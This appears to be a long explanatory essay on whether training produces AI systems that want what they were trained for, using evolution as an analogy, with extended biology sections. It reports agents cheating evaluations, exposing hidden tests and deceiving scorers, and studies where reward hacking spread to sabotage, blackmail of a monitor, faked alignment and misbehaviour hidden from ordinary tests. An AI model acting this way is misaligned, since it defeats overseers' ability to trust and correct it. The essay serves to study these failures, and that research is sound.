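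These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents on the message board were also a small fraction of all those OpenAI launched, so the incident can't show how often agents in general behave this way.

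### Score, habit or error

This kind of behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The system may choose actions because it predicts that they will raise the score. It may be repeating, out of learned habit, test-passing tactics that training rewarded in similar situations, much as a squirrel hides nuts by instinct. Or it may have made an error, such as misreading the rules.

Error explains the evidence least well. A model is unlikely to accidentally write code that exposes hidden tests, and the ExploitGym agents discussed the scorer at length and knew they were breaking the rules. The gap between METR's figures doesn't rule out error, however, because METR counts something as cheating only if it improves the result, which leaves out mistakes that made the result worse.

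It is harder to tell whether an agent is pursuing a high score or acting from habit, because training often rewards both equally. An agent that pursues a high score can earn the same reward as one that searches for hidden tests out of habit. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point about chatbots, whose training data fits "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" equally well.

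The agents' large joint projects look more like the pursuit of a goal than like habit, since few habits seem specific enough to produce them. But Wijk and colleagues mention that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so some of what looked inventive in July may have been behavior they had already practiced. A general habit of trying another route whenever one fails could also look a lot like pursuing a goal to an outside observer.

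Experiments could tell the explanations apart, since they lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | Pursuit of the score | Learned habit | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the system that nobody will score its work | Cheating stops | Cheating continues | Errors continue |
| Block the tactics that training rewarded | The system finds new ones | Cheating mostly stops | Errors continue |
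| Repeat the task many times | Methods vary, but they tend to raise the score | The same few methods recur | Errors lower the score as well as raise it |
| Suppress the system's internal representation of the scorer | Cheating stops | Cheating continues when familiar cues appear | Little changes |

The first experiment may be hard to run. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, and a system that pursues scores might suspect it is being scored even when it isn't. The last experiment requires researchers to find the right representation, which is much harder for "the scorer" than for "rabbit".

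Training records would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Habit would become a more plausible explanation if agents had earned reward for a tactic many times before using it elsewhere, while pursuit of a goal would become more plausible if they used tactics that had never earned reward.

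The answer affects what developers should do. Training against one tactic may be enough to remove a habit, but a system that pursues the score would look for another, preferably one its trainers can't see. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection, much as Ofria's digital organisms came to pass his test.

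## How selecting for one thing can produce agents that want another

An agent that looks for hidden tests because training rewarded it for passing them has a tendency that no engineer chose. According to the product comparison, natural selection gave people most of their desires in much the same way, and training will give AI systems aims their designers did not choose. The argument has four steps.

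1. Selection rewards behaviour. An animal that eats enough leaves more offspring, whatever makes it eat.
2. The cheapest internal cause of that behaviour is usually a simple drive toward something the animal can sense, so selection tends to produce that drive first.
3. The drive matches the criterion only in conditions like those in which it evolved.
4. New abilities and surroundings separate the two, and the creature follows the drive.

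Human ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and honey, which gave them energy. They didn't need to understand energy to benefit. In modern food, sweetness is a less reliable sign of useful energy. Ice cream contains more sugar and fat than almost anything those ancestors could find, so a taste that once helped prevent starvation now leads people to overeat. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes sweet but provides hardly any energy. Contraception is more like sucralose than ice cream, because it lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having the children that made the desire spread.

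Yudkowsky and Soares called chapter 4 of their book "You Don't Get What You Train For". The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, asks why training wouldn't remove wrong wants if they are a disadvantage. On the four-step account, training removes only what lowers the score during training, and a love of sweetness did little harm while sweet food was scarce. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an obedient AI might one day invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", for example by preferring artificial requests that are easy to satisfy over requests from real people.

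The economist Robin Hanson quotes that line in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of the book. He doubts that a mind's past training is no guide to what it will want later. The example of sweetness partly supports him. Predicting ice cream would have been very hard, but anyone who understood the taste for sugar could have predicted that people would like concentrated sugar and not gravel. Hanson also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would imply that human descendants, who will change as well, will also lose everything of value. One reader replied that careful changes to an engine may keep it working while random ones will ruin it. If so, much depends on how well AI developers understand the changes they make.

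Yudkowsky discusses when the fourth step happens in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In point 15, he argues that farming left human desires tied to fitness, and that contraception and other advanced technology separated them much later, "in one very fast burst" by evolutionary standards. He expects that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities would likewise expose many problems at about the same time. This depends on the gain being sharp, which Kraus (2025) considers far from certain in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus thinks developers could keep learning from each generation of systems if progress were gradual.

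### Why early humans could not have wanted fitness

In point 16 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky claims that even training a system hard on an exact criterion does not by itself make it represent that criterion and keep pursuing it in new conditions. His evidence is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". He thinks the same should be expected of other trained minds for a deep theoretical reason, which is that a search stops at the first solutions that work, and those do not aim at the criterion itself.

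The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers an explanation for why humans evolved a taste for sugar rather than a concern for nutrition itself. Making an animal care about nutrition would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting that knowledge to its preferences. A taste for sugar only required connecting taste buds to a reward system that already existed.

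Suppose each of these changes arises in one birth in a million, and a species has a million births per generation. The connection for sugar then arises about once a generation. If each of the other three changes is useless without the others, a single newborn will acquire all three about once in a trillion generations. Useless mutations sometimes persist by chance, so the wait for all three would be much shorter, but the taste for sugar would still almost certainly come first.

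Wanting fitness would have been even harder. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not observe DNA or learn from experience how their actions affected its spread. Their genes would have had to build in a model of DNA and of everything that influences fitness, and each person would still have had to work out what to do. Pain makes a child avoid stubbing a toe without any calculation, whereas a child who relied on wanting fitness would first have to realize that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

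This explanation applies less well to language models, because they are pretrained on a great deal of text about helpfulness. Later training for helpfulness doesn't have to create the concept from scratch, though it still has to make the models act on it.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues make the argument more formally. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Training sometimes produces a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches among plans or actions. The criterion it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. Natural selection is a base optimizer, and a human brain that makes plans is a mesa-optimizer. A plant is not a mesa-optimizer, because it only carries out responses that selection has already tuned.

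Training searches for parameters θ that maximize O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the system's behaviour. If the system is a perfect mesa-optimizer, π_θ is whatever behaviour maximizes O_mesa. Training scores only the behaviour, so two systems that behave identically in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers mainly where tasks vary a lot. In their simple model, training has P units of optimization to spend, and building an inner search that contributes x units to every situation costs f(x). Training divides the rest among N situations that each need a different response, so each situation receives

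(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best inner search contributes 5 units to each situation, and prepared responses contribute 97.5. With 60 situations, the best search contributes 30 units to each, and prepared responses contribute fewer than 2. Without any inner search, each of the 60 situations would receive about 17 units.

A mesa-optimizer need not have the wrong objective, but Hubinger and colleagues describe several conditions that make this more likely:

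- The training data fits many objectives, as in the mazes where every door was red.
- The right objective takes a lot of computation to pursue. A system that values useful proxies directly can spend its effort on planning instead of working out what leads to the base objective.
- The right objective is complicated to represent. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and there are usually many wrong objectives to choose from, some of them simpler than the right one.
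- Training improves the system in small steps. Pursuing a proxy may require fewer working parts than pursuing the base objective, so the proxy can develop first.

The last condition leaves some room for optimism, since a system might start by pursuing proxies and become better aligned as training continues. Hubinger and colleagues made these arguments on theoretical grounds and did not test them.

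### The agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralization, a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

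When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned just as much reward in training as seeking the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

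When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough to produce an agent that sought coins anywhere.

The remedy did not always work so easily. In a maze where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training provided twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They treated a means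 to the reward as though it were valuable in itself, much as people treat sweetness.

It's less clear that the CoinRun agent wanted anything. The part of its network that selected actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted reward had learned to assign high value to a location. The experiment does show that an agent trained with a correct reward can competently pursue something else, and that better training can prevent this. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. Many more features coincide in a large language model's training, and nobody has a complete list of them.

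### Turner's argument about reward

Alexander Turner accepts that training does not generally make a system want its training criterion, but he does not find this discouraging. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his blog, TurnTrout, he argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce an agent whose main aim is reward. Such an agent would reliably prefer getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

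His argument depends on how reward changes a network. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it. If none of those processes involved the button, training does not strengthen a desire for the button. The robot may later learn that pressing the button would change its own network. But by then it cares about putting trash away, so it would have a reason not to press the button, since becoming a robot that presses buttons would leave the trash on the floor.

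Evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at fitness. Turner cites this in reply to people who argue that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents with high reward. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. Yudkowsky uses the same fact about evolution to warn about AI.

They draw different conclusions partly because the evolutionary case involves two things, fitness and what people want, while AI training involves three: the score, what the designers want, and what the system comes to want. A system that doesn't care about its score may still want what its designers hoped for. Turner's robot ignores the button and cares about trash, which is what its owner wants. The CoinRun agent's aim matched neither its reward nor its designers' wishes, since both were for the coin. Human desires show that a creature's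 aims can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but because evolution had no designer, they can't show how far an AI's aims would differ from its designers' wishes.

Yudkowsky and Turner still disagree, but about something narrower. According to MIRI's list, no known method can give a system a chosen aim or verify that the system has it. In a reply on TurnTrout, Turner agrees that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence values compatible with human ones. He thinks the main difficulty is that training may instil values nobody wanted, but he sees no separate tendency for good values to fail as abilities grow.

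Yudkowsky argues that a false belief leads to failures that training can correct, while a wrong aim may score well until conditions change. Turner responds with the example of an AI that has come to care about bananas. It has a reason to preserve that aim as it becomes more capable, since losing it would mean fewer bananas. He admits that the argument is not airtight. It also applies equally well to an AI that cares about fruit in general when its designers wanted it to care about bananas. If he is right, an aim may last once training has instilled it, whether it is good or slightly wrong.

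Turner has also become less confident that systems won't seek reward. In 2025 he acknowledged that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. In a later post on TurnTrout, he distinguishes wanting the reward signal from finding unintended solutions to a task, and says that nearly all observed reward hacking involves unintended solutions. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably puts reward before the task.

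The ExploitGym agents are a harder case for Turner because they tried to mislead what they believed was the scorer. He lists deceiving the process that assigns reward as one sign of the behaviour he predicts won't arise. But one incident does not show that the agents would reliably choose a high score over a completed task.

### When reward hacking spreads

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the results. Models learned to reward hack on programming tasks, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to much broader misconduct.

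The most reliable remedy in the study, called inoculation prompting, changed how the training prompt described reward hacking but left the reward alone. When the prompt said that hacking was acceptable, models still learned to hack but did not develop the other misconduct. Turner's account suggests that rewarding a model for what it thinks of as cheating may strengthen a willingness to cheat along with the trick, while rewarding it for a hack it has permission to use may strengthen something closer to obedience.

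Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to hack did so nearly every time by the end of training. The researchers then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Two of the measures used invented situations in which a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct.

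| Training | Result on the combined misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking without permission | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Reward hacking with permission in the prompt | About the same as models that never learned to hack |
| Documents approving of reward hacking, then reward hacking without permission | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents to teach the model in advance what the prompt would otherwise have told it. The documents described reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. After reading them, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking even under hostile questioning, but it became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. When similar documents instead linked hacking to particular ethical views that had no earlier connection with it, models that later learned to hack adopted those views. The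 researchers conclude that it is easier to give a model a new association than to override an old one. The result also means that people trying to choose a system's aims may not be able to predict from its stated beliefs what further training will do to it.

Evidence on the prompt is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a related prompt on two smaller models. The models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when a line added to the prompt encouraged it, but hardly ever once the line was removed.

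Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies can hide misaligned behaviour from ordinary tests. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when asked to format its answer as Python code. Models trained with inoculation prompting also behaved well on ordinary questions, but they misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again, and sometimes when given a harmless prompt of similar form or even one with the opposite meaning.

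These models learned by imitating examples, while Anthropic's learned from reward. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training was closer to Anthropic's, with examples that came from the model itself or included reasoning. Exposing a model like these is harder than exposing the CoinRun agent, where researchers only had to move the coin, because a tester has to guess which detail of the training prompts the misconduct depends on.

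## Whether natural selection has a goal that humans have failed

The product comparison starts from the claims that natural selection shaped people by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, and that people mostly do not aim at it. Writers on AI usually take both claims for granted and argue about what follows. Some critics reject the claims, either because they doubt that selection maximizes fitness or because they think people are doing very well by the standard of fitness.

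### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself evolutionary theory, published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from parents to offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives its usual form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a measurable trait, such as the length of a bird's bill, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Fitness, w, is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the part of the change due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the number of offspring each parent has. It covers everything except selection, including mutation and changes in the environment.

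Suppose half the birds in a population have 10-millimetre bills and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12-millimetre bills and leave three. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and bill length is 1, so selection lengthens the average bill by 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 millimetres. If a food shortage also leaves every chick's bill 0.7 millimetres shorter than its parent's, the average bill shrinks by 0.2 millimetres, even though selection favoured longer bills.

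The change in bill length depends only on relative success. If a disease killed half of all chicks at random, both terms on the right would halve and so would w̄, so the change would stay the same. A trait can therefore spread as fast in a population that is dying out as in one that is growing.

Critics including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank had used the word earlier, but he meant that the equation restates the total change exactly and usefully separates selection from everything else. Without further assumptions, the equation can't predict evolution over many generations, and it can't show by itself that selection has a goal.

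One test is to let the trait z be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so selection's own contribution to average fitness is never negative either. But the equation's other term can be negative, and it sometimes outweighs selection's contribution.

### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game, which Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1973, shows how this happens. Animals of one species meet in pairs and compete for a prize worth 2 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury means 4 fewer offspring. A dove makes threats but retreats from a hawk.

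When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. These payoffs add to whatever offspring the animals would have had anyway. If a share p of the population are hawks, the expected payoff is −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p for a hawk and 1 − p for a dove, and the average over everyone is 1 − 2p².

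| Share of hawks | Hawk's average | Dove's average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 (for the first hawk) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

In a population of doves, each dove averages a payoff of 1. The first hawk does twice as well as its neighbours, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. At that point hawks and doves both average 0.5. If hawks start out as more than half, doves do better and the hawks' share falls back to half. Selection has halved the average payoff without any change in climate, food or predators.

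When the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize, the share of hawks settles at the value divided by the loss. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses a prize worth 2 and an injury loss of 10, which gives 20 per cent hawks and an average gain of 0.8. More dangerous fights leave the population better off, because fewer animals fight.

Forests may have a similar history. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another, and each has grown wood with energy it could have used to grow fruit.

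### Fisher's theorem

The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher is often credited with proving the opposite. His 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, many biologists took the theorem to mean that selection always makes populations fitter. For decades, others regarded the theorem as at best approximately true.

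On the modern reading, which Price began in 1972 and Warren Ewens developed, the theorem is exactly true but concerns only part of the change. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the whole change in average fitness as

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

where p lists the frequencies of the genes, p′ lists their frequencies afterwards, and b lists the average effect of each gene on fitness. The first term is what would happen if genes changed in frequency while their effects stayed the same. Fisher's theorem is about this term alone. The second term covers changes in the effects themselves, some of which selection causes by changing which genes are common.

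The hawk example illustrates both terms. Suppose hawks rise from 10 to 11 per cent of the population. At the old payoffs, a hawk does 0.8 better than a dove, so the first term adds 0.008 to the average. But the extra hawks make encounters worse for everybody, so the second term subtracts 0.012. The average therefore falls by about 0.004, even though Fisher's theorem still holds.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, compares this to selection pushing a population uphill while also reshaping the landscape. Fisher never claimed otherwise, and Frank reports that in 1941 Fisher wondered why his colleague Sewall Wright kept reading the theorem as a statement about how average fitness evolves. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a version of the theorem in which variance in fitness determines how fast a population's make-up changes, whether or not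 the change is an improvement.

### Organisms as maximizers

Average fitness does rise reliably in some models, such as that of a single gene with constant effects in a population that mates at random. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have a fitness of 1, people with no copy have 0.9 because they catch malaria, and people with two copies have 0.2 because they have sickle-cell anaemia. The variant settles at one-ninth of all copies of the gene, where average fitness peaks at about 0.91. One newborn in 81 then has the anaemia, so many people are far from the best available condition even when average fitness is at its maximum.

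Even this kind of maximization can fail when more than one gene is involved. Birch cites a two-gene model, published by Patrick Moran in 1964, in which average fitness falls even though each combination of genes has a constant fitness. Sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations, so genes that helped a parent may harm its offspring.

The biologist Alan Grafen defends a claim about individuals instead of averages. Biologists who study behaviour often predict what an animal will do by treating it as if it were trying to maximize its inclusive fitness, without supposing that it has this aim. Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to justify the method by proving links between changes in gene frequency and optimal choices. Roughly, when every organism already does the best it can, selection has no differences in success to act on, and no available alternative would spread.

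The hawk-dove game fits this better than it fits the claim about averages. When half the animals are hawks, no animal would gain by switching strategies, a state game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Yet on average the animals do half as well as they would in a population of doves.

People with sickle-cell anaemia are harder to account for, because their population has stopped changing and they are plainly not doing as well as a human body can. Peter Hammerstein answers by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It may make several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final one where individuals do behave optimally. For example, a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without the anaemia would start the population changing again.

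In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch argues that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's links establish a biologically meaningful maximization principle, and he suspects that no universal one exists. He would rather look for principles that hold under stated conditions and then show that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, doubts that organisms always maximize inclusive fitness when their actions interact. In calculating inclusive fitness, biologists usually credit an animal with the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. This is simple when each act of help has a fixed effect, but if two animals can bring down large prey only by hunting together, it is much less clear how much each contributed to the gain. Okasha also argues that treating an organism as an agent with a goal makes sense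 only if its parts evolved to serve the same end.

A gene can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Normally, a gene reaches half of its carrier's offspring. In house mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype reaches about nine-tenths of a male carrier's offspring, and it persists although mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. A rare gene that reached every offspring could spread even if its carriers had 40 per cent fewer of them. If other animals had ten offspring each, a carrier would have six, all with the gene, whereas an ordinary gene would reach five of the ten.

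This evidence shows that selection does not always raise the fitness of populations or perfect every organism. But the first premise of the product comparison requires only that variants spread or disappear according to how many copies of themselves they leave, as the hawks, the sickle-cell variant and the t haplotype all did.

### Sotala's argument that fitness is a measure

The writer Kaj Sotala denies even this weaker premise. He thinks that selection is for traits rather than for fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

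He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. In a population of 100, he lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light variant of the colour gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. He says he was breeding the moths to be light, and that it would be odd to describe him as breeding them for fitness. The two fitness values measure how much he favoured lightness, and the arithmetic would be the same if birds had done the choosing.

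What selection favours also changes, sometimes to its opposite. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects themselves. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin helps them spread. Once only protected bacteria remain, the toxin kills no competitors and wastes energy, so selection removes it. Without the toxin, the antidote also wastes energy and then disappears. The population is then defenceless, and a bacterium that makes both can take over again. Sotala compares this to a Go program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently.

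He concludes that selection never trained human ancestors on one fixed objective. It favoured wanting sex, wanting and caring for children, and many other things, and people still want most of these. An AI that developers trained steadily toward one goal might keep it even more reliably.

One reply is that training conditions in reinforcement learning also shift. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beat early opponents stopped working once later ones had learned to counter it. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout training, and only the way to win changed. His critic says the same of the bacteria, because selection always depended on how many descendants they left.

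The critic has the stronger argument here. "Selection for the toxin" and "selection against the toxin" each describe one phase of the cycle, but neither explains why one phase follows the other. The number of copies each variant leaves explains both phases and the switch between them. Light and dark moths in the wild don't alternate at random either. Each colour spreads when it hides moths from birds. The breeder, by contrast, started with a preference for light moths, and that preference made them fitter.

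Choosing the target after seeing the result is also risky. If selection was "for" whatever desires people turned out to have, then no outcome could have counted as a failure.

Sotala's argument is stronger as a claim about learning. AlphaGo had the computing power to search for winning moves throughout its training, whereas human ancestors had no concept of fitness to aim at. This difference limits what we can infer from human motives about a system that understands its objective during training.

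### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 post, argues that writers on AI risk confuse two meanings of "gene". The word can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, something that makes offspring resemble their parents. According to the post, selection spreads genes in the second sense, and fitness has nothing to do with the number of DNA molecules.

Natural selection does not favor animals simply for carrying more copies of the DNA molecule. If it did, we would expect animals to fill their cells with spare DNA, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. An organism that made a trillion extra copies of its genome but had no offspring would still have low evolutionary fitness.

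People who use the product comparison sometimes say that humans may care about their children, and even about passing on some of their traits, but not about their genes. According to the post, spreading one's genes consists of passing on traits. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so on this view they are at least partly aligned with selection.

The distinction is sound, with an exception that the post mentions. Some stretches of DNA, called transposable elements, copy themselves around the genome whether or not they help the organism, and their remains make up nearly half of human DNA. The correction removes one bad argument for human misalignment, which is that people don't care about a molecule. It leaves open how much people want to pass on their traits. A person content with two children wants some of what selection favours, but much less than he could have.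 A reader of the post remarked that humans do far better than chance at producing babies and far worse than the optimum, and that one can call this aligned or misaligned as one likes.

### Success by numbers

Jacob Cannell sees no warning about AI in the human record. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he scores our species by how many copies of its genes exist. He puts humans above 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. The comparison is fair on that measure, since there are more than eight billion people and probably a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees.

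Cannell argues that if intelligence regularly broke the link between what animals want and what selection favours, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that lost interest in reproducing, and nobody has found any. He grants that humans would not be here if their own ancestors had failed in this way, but this does not explain the lack of ruins from other species. The absence of ruins is still weak evidence, because no other species is known to have reached the stage at which the test would apply.

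Readers objected that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. A gene's share can rise while its number of copies falls. Suppose carriers of gene A leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but A's spread reduces everyone's offspring, by 20 per cent once every individual carries it. Carriers always out-reproduce non-carriers, so A takes over. Each individual then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as in the original population. If that population was just replacing itself, it now shrinks by 12 per cent a generation. A gene with the opposite effects would have made the population grow if it had spread, but selection would have eliminated it.

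Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger units. When such genes spread through a population, it dies out and others replace it. That does happen, but selection between populations is usually the weaker force, for the reason given in the example of the foxes and rabbits. He also says that humans succeed by any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure makes no difference. But it does, because a gene's share of the gene pool can rise only if another's falls, so a whole species can neither succeed nor fail by that measure.

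Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gives a different reason to question whether humans have abandoned the goal of natural selection. She suggests that selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stay in people's minds and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, humans look surprisingly promising. They might spread to other galaxies, which hardly anything else could do, even though the urges that brought them this far evolved for life on the savannah. She adds that they may also destroy themselves.

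Her standard is so broad that it no longer describes the process biologists study, which readily favours a gene that drives its own population to extinction. More seriously, survival helps with almost any aim. Someone who wants to write symphonies, get rich or raise a family has a reason to stay alive, so human survival is weak evidence that people adopted selection's criterion. Applied to AI, the same standard would suggest that advanced systems will be good at continuing to exist, which is not what people worry about.

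### How many children people have

The usual evidence that people have abandoned fitness is that they have few children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.3 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself where most children survive. More than half of all countries are now below that, including South Korea, where the rate was 0.72 in 2023.

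People can have many more children. Married women among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control, averaged about ten in the first half of the twentieth century. Men can have even more. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would want to do the same, but few men in rich countries have tried.

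More births do not always mean higher fitness. Like Williams's birds that lay fewer eggs, parents who stop at two children might have more grandchildren because they can give each child more. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of some 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Smaller families produced descendants with better education and higher incomes, but fewer of them in every later generation the researchers could follow. Having fewer children therefore reduced fitness, at least in that society.

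According to Sotala, low birth rates are not new. People limited their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or neglecting newborns. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to carry and slow to become useful, while farmers have large ones because children can work. On his account, people have always weighed children against other things and still do. Robin Hanson has suggested that people are returning to the habits of foragers because they have become wealthier. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them.

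This is a good correction to the idea that people wanted only sex and that children followed by accident. But a forager who couldn't carry two infants on the march may well have raised more surviving children by forgoing the second. Parents in Stockholm or Seoul don't face that limit. Weighing children against other things once tended to serve fitness but now often works against it, as the product comparison claims.

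### Whether selection will reverse the decline

Low fertility may not last. Children from large families make up more than their share of the next generation, and if they inherit some of their parents' inclination to have children, average fertility will rise.

The Price equation gives a rough estimate of how fast selection could raise fertility. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. The selection term is then 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1, so the average child's mother has one more child than the average woman. If daughters inherited their mothers' family size exactly, fertility would rise to 2.5 in one generation. If they inherit only a tenth of the difference, the equation's second term subtracts 0.9 and fertility rises by 0.1. Getting from 1.5 to 2.1 would then take six generations, or about 180 years, provided that the variance rises in proportion to the average and nothing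 else changes.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page built a more careful model of this kind in 2019. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle near a long-term average. Collins and Page treated fertility as partly heritable. In their model, it tended to rise, and world population grew larger than in the official forecasts. There is some evidence that selection can act on human reproduction this quickly. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) studied church records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, where women's age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. They attributed much of the change to genes.

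But everything else does change. World fertility fell by more than half in about sixty years, or roughly two generations, far faster than selection could raise it under the assumptions above. A tendency that raised fertility in one century may not do so in the next. A strong sex drive, for example, probably led to more children before the pill than it does now. Families also pass on religion and custom. The Amish, another North American community with large families, double in number about every twenty years, and this requires no genetic difference from their neighbours as long as most of their children stay.

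A reversal of the decline in birth rates would not refute the claim that people today have failed at natural selection's goal. If the decline ends because people who wanted few children left few descendants, selection will have replaced them with people who want more.

### Genes, individuals and the species

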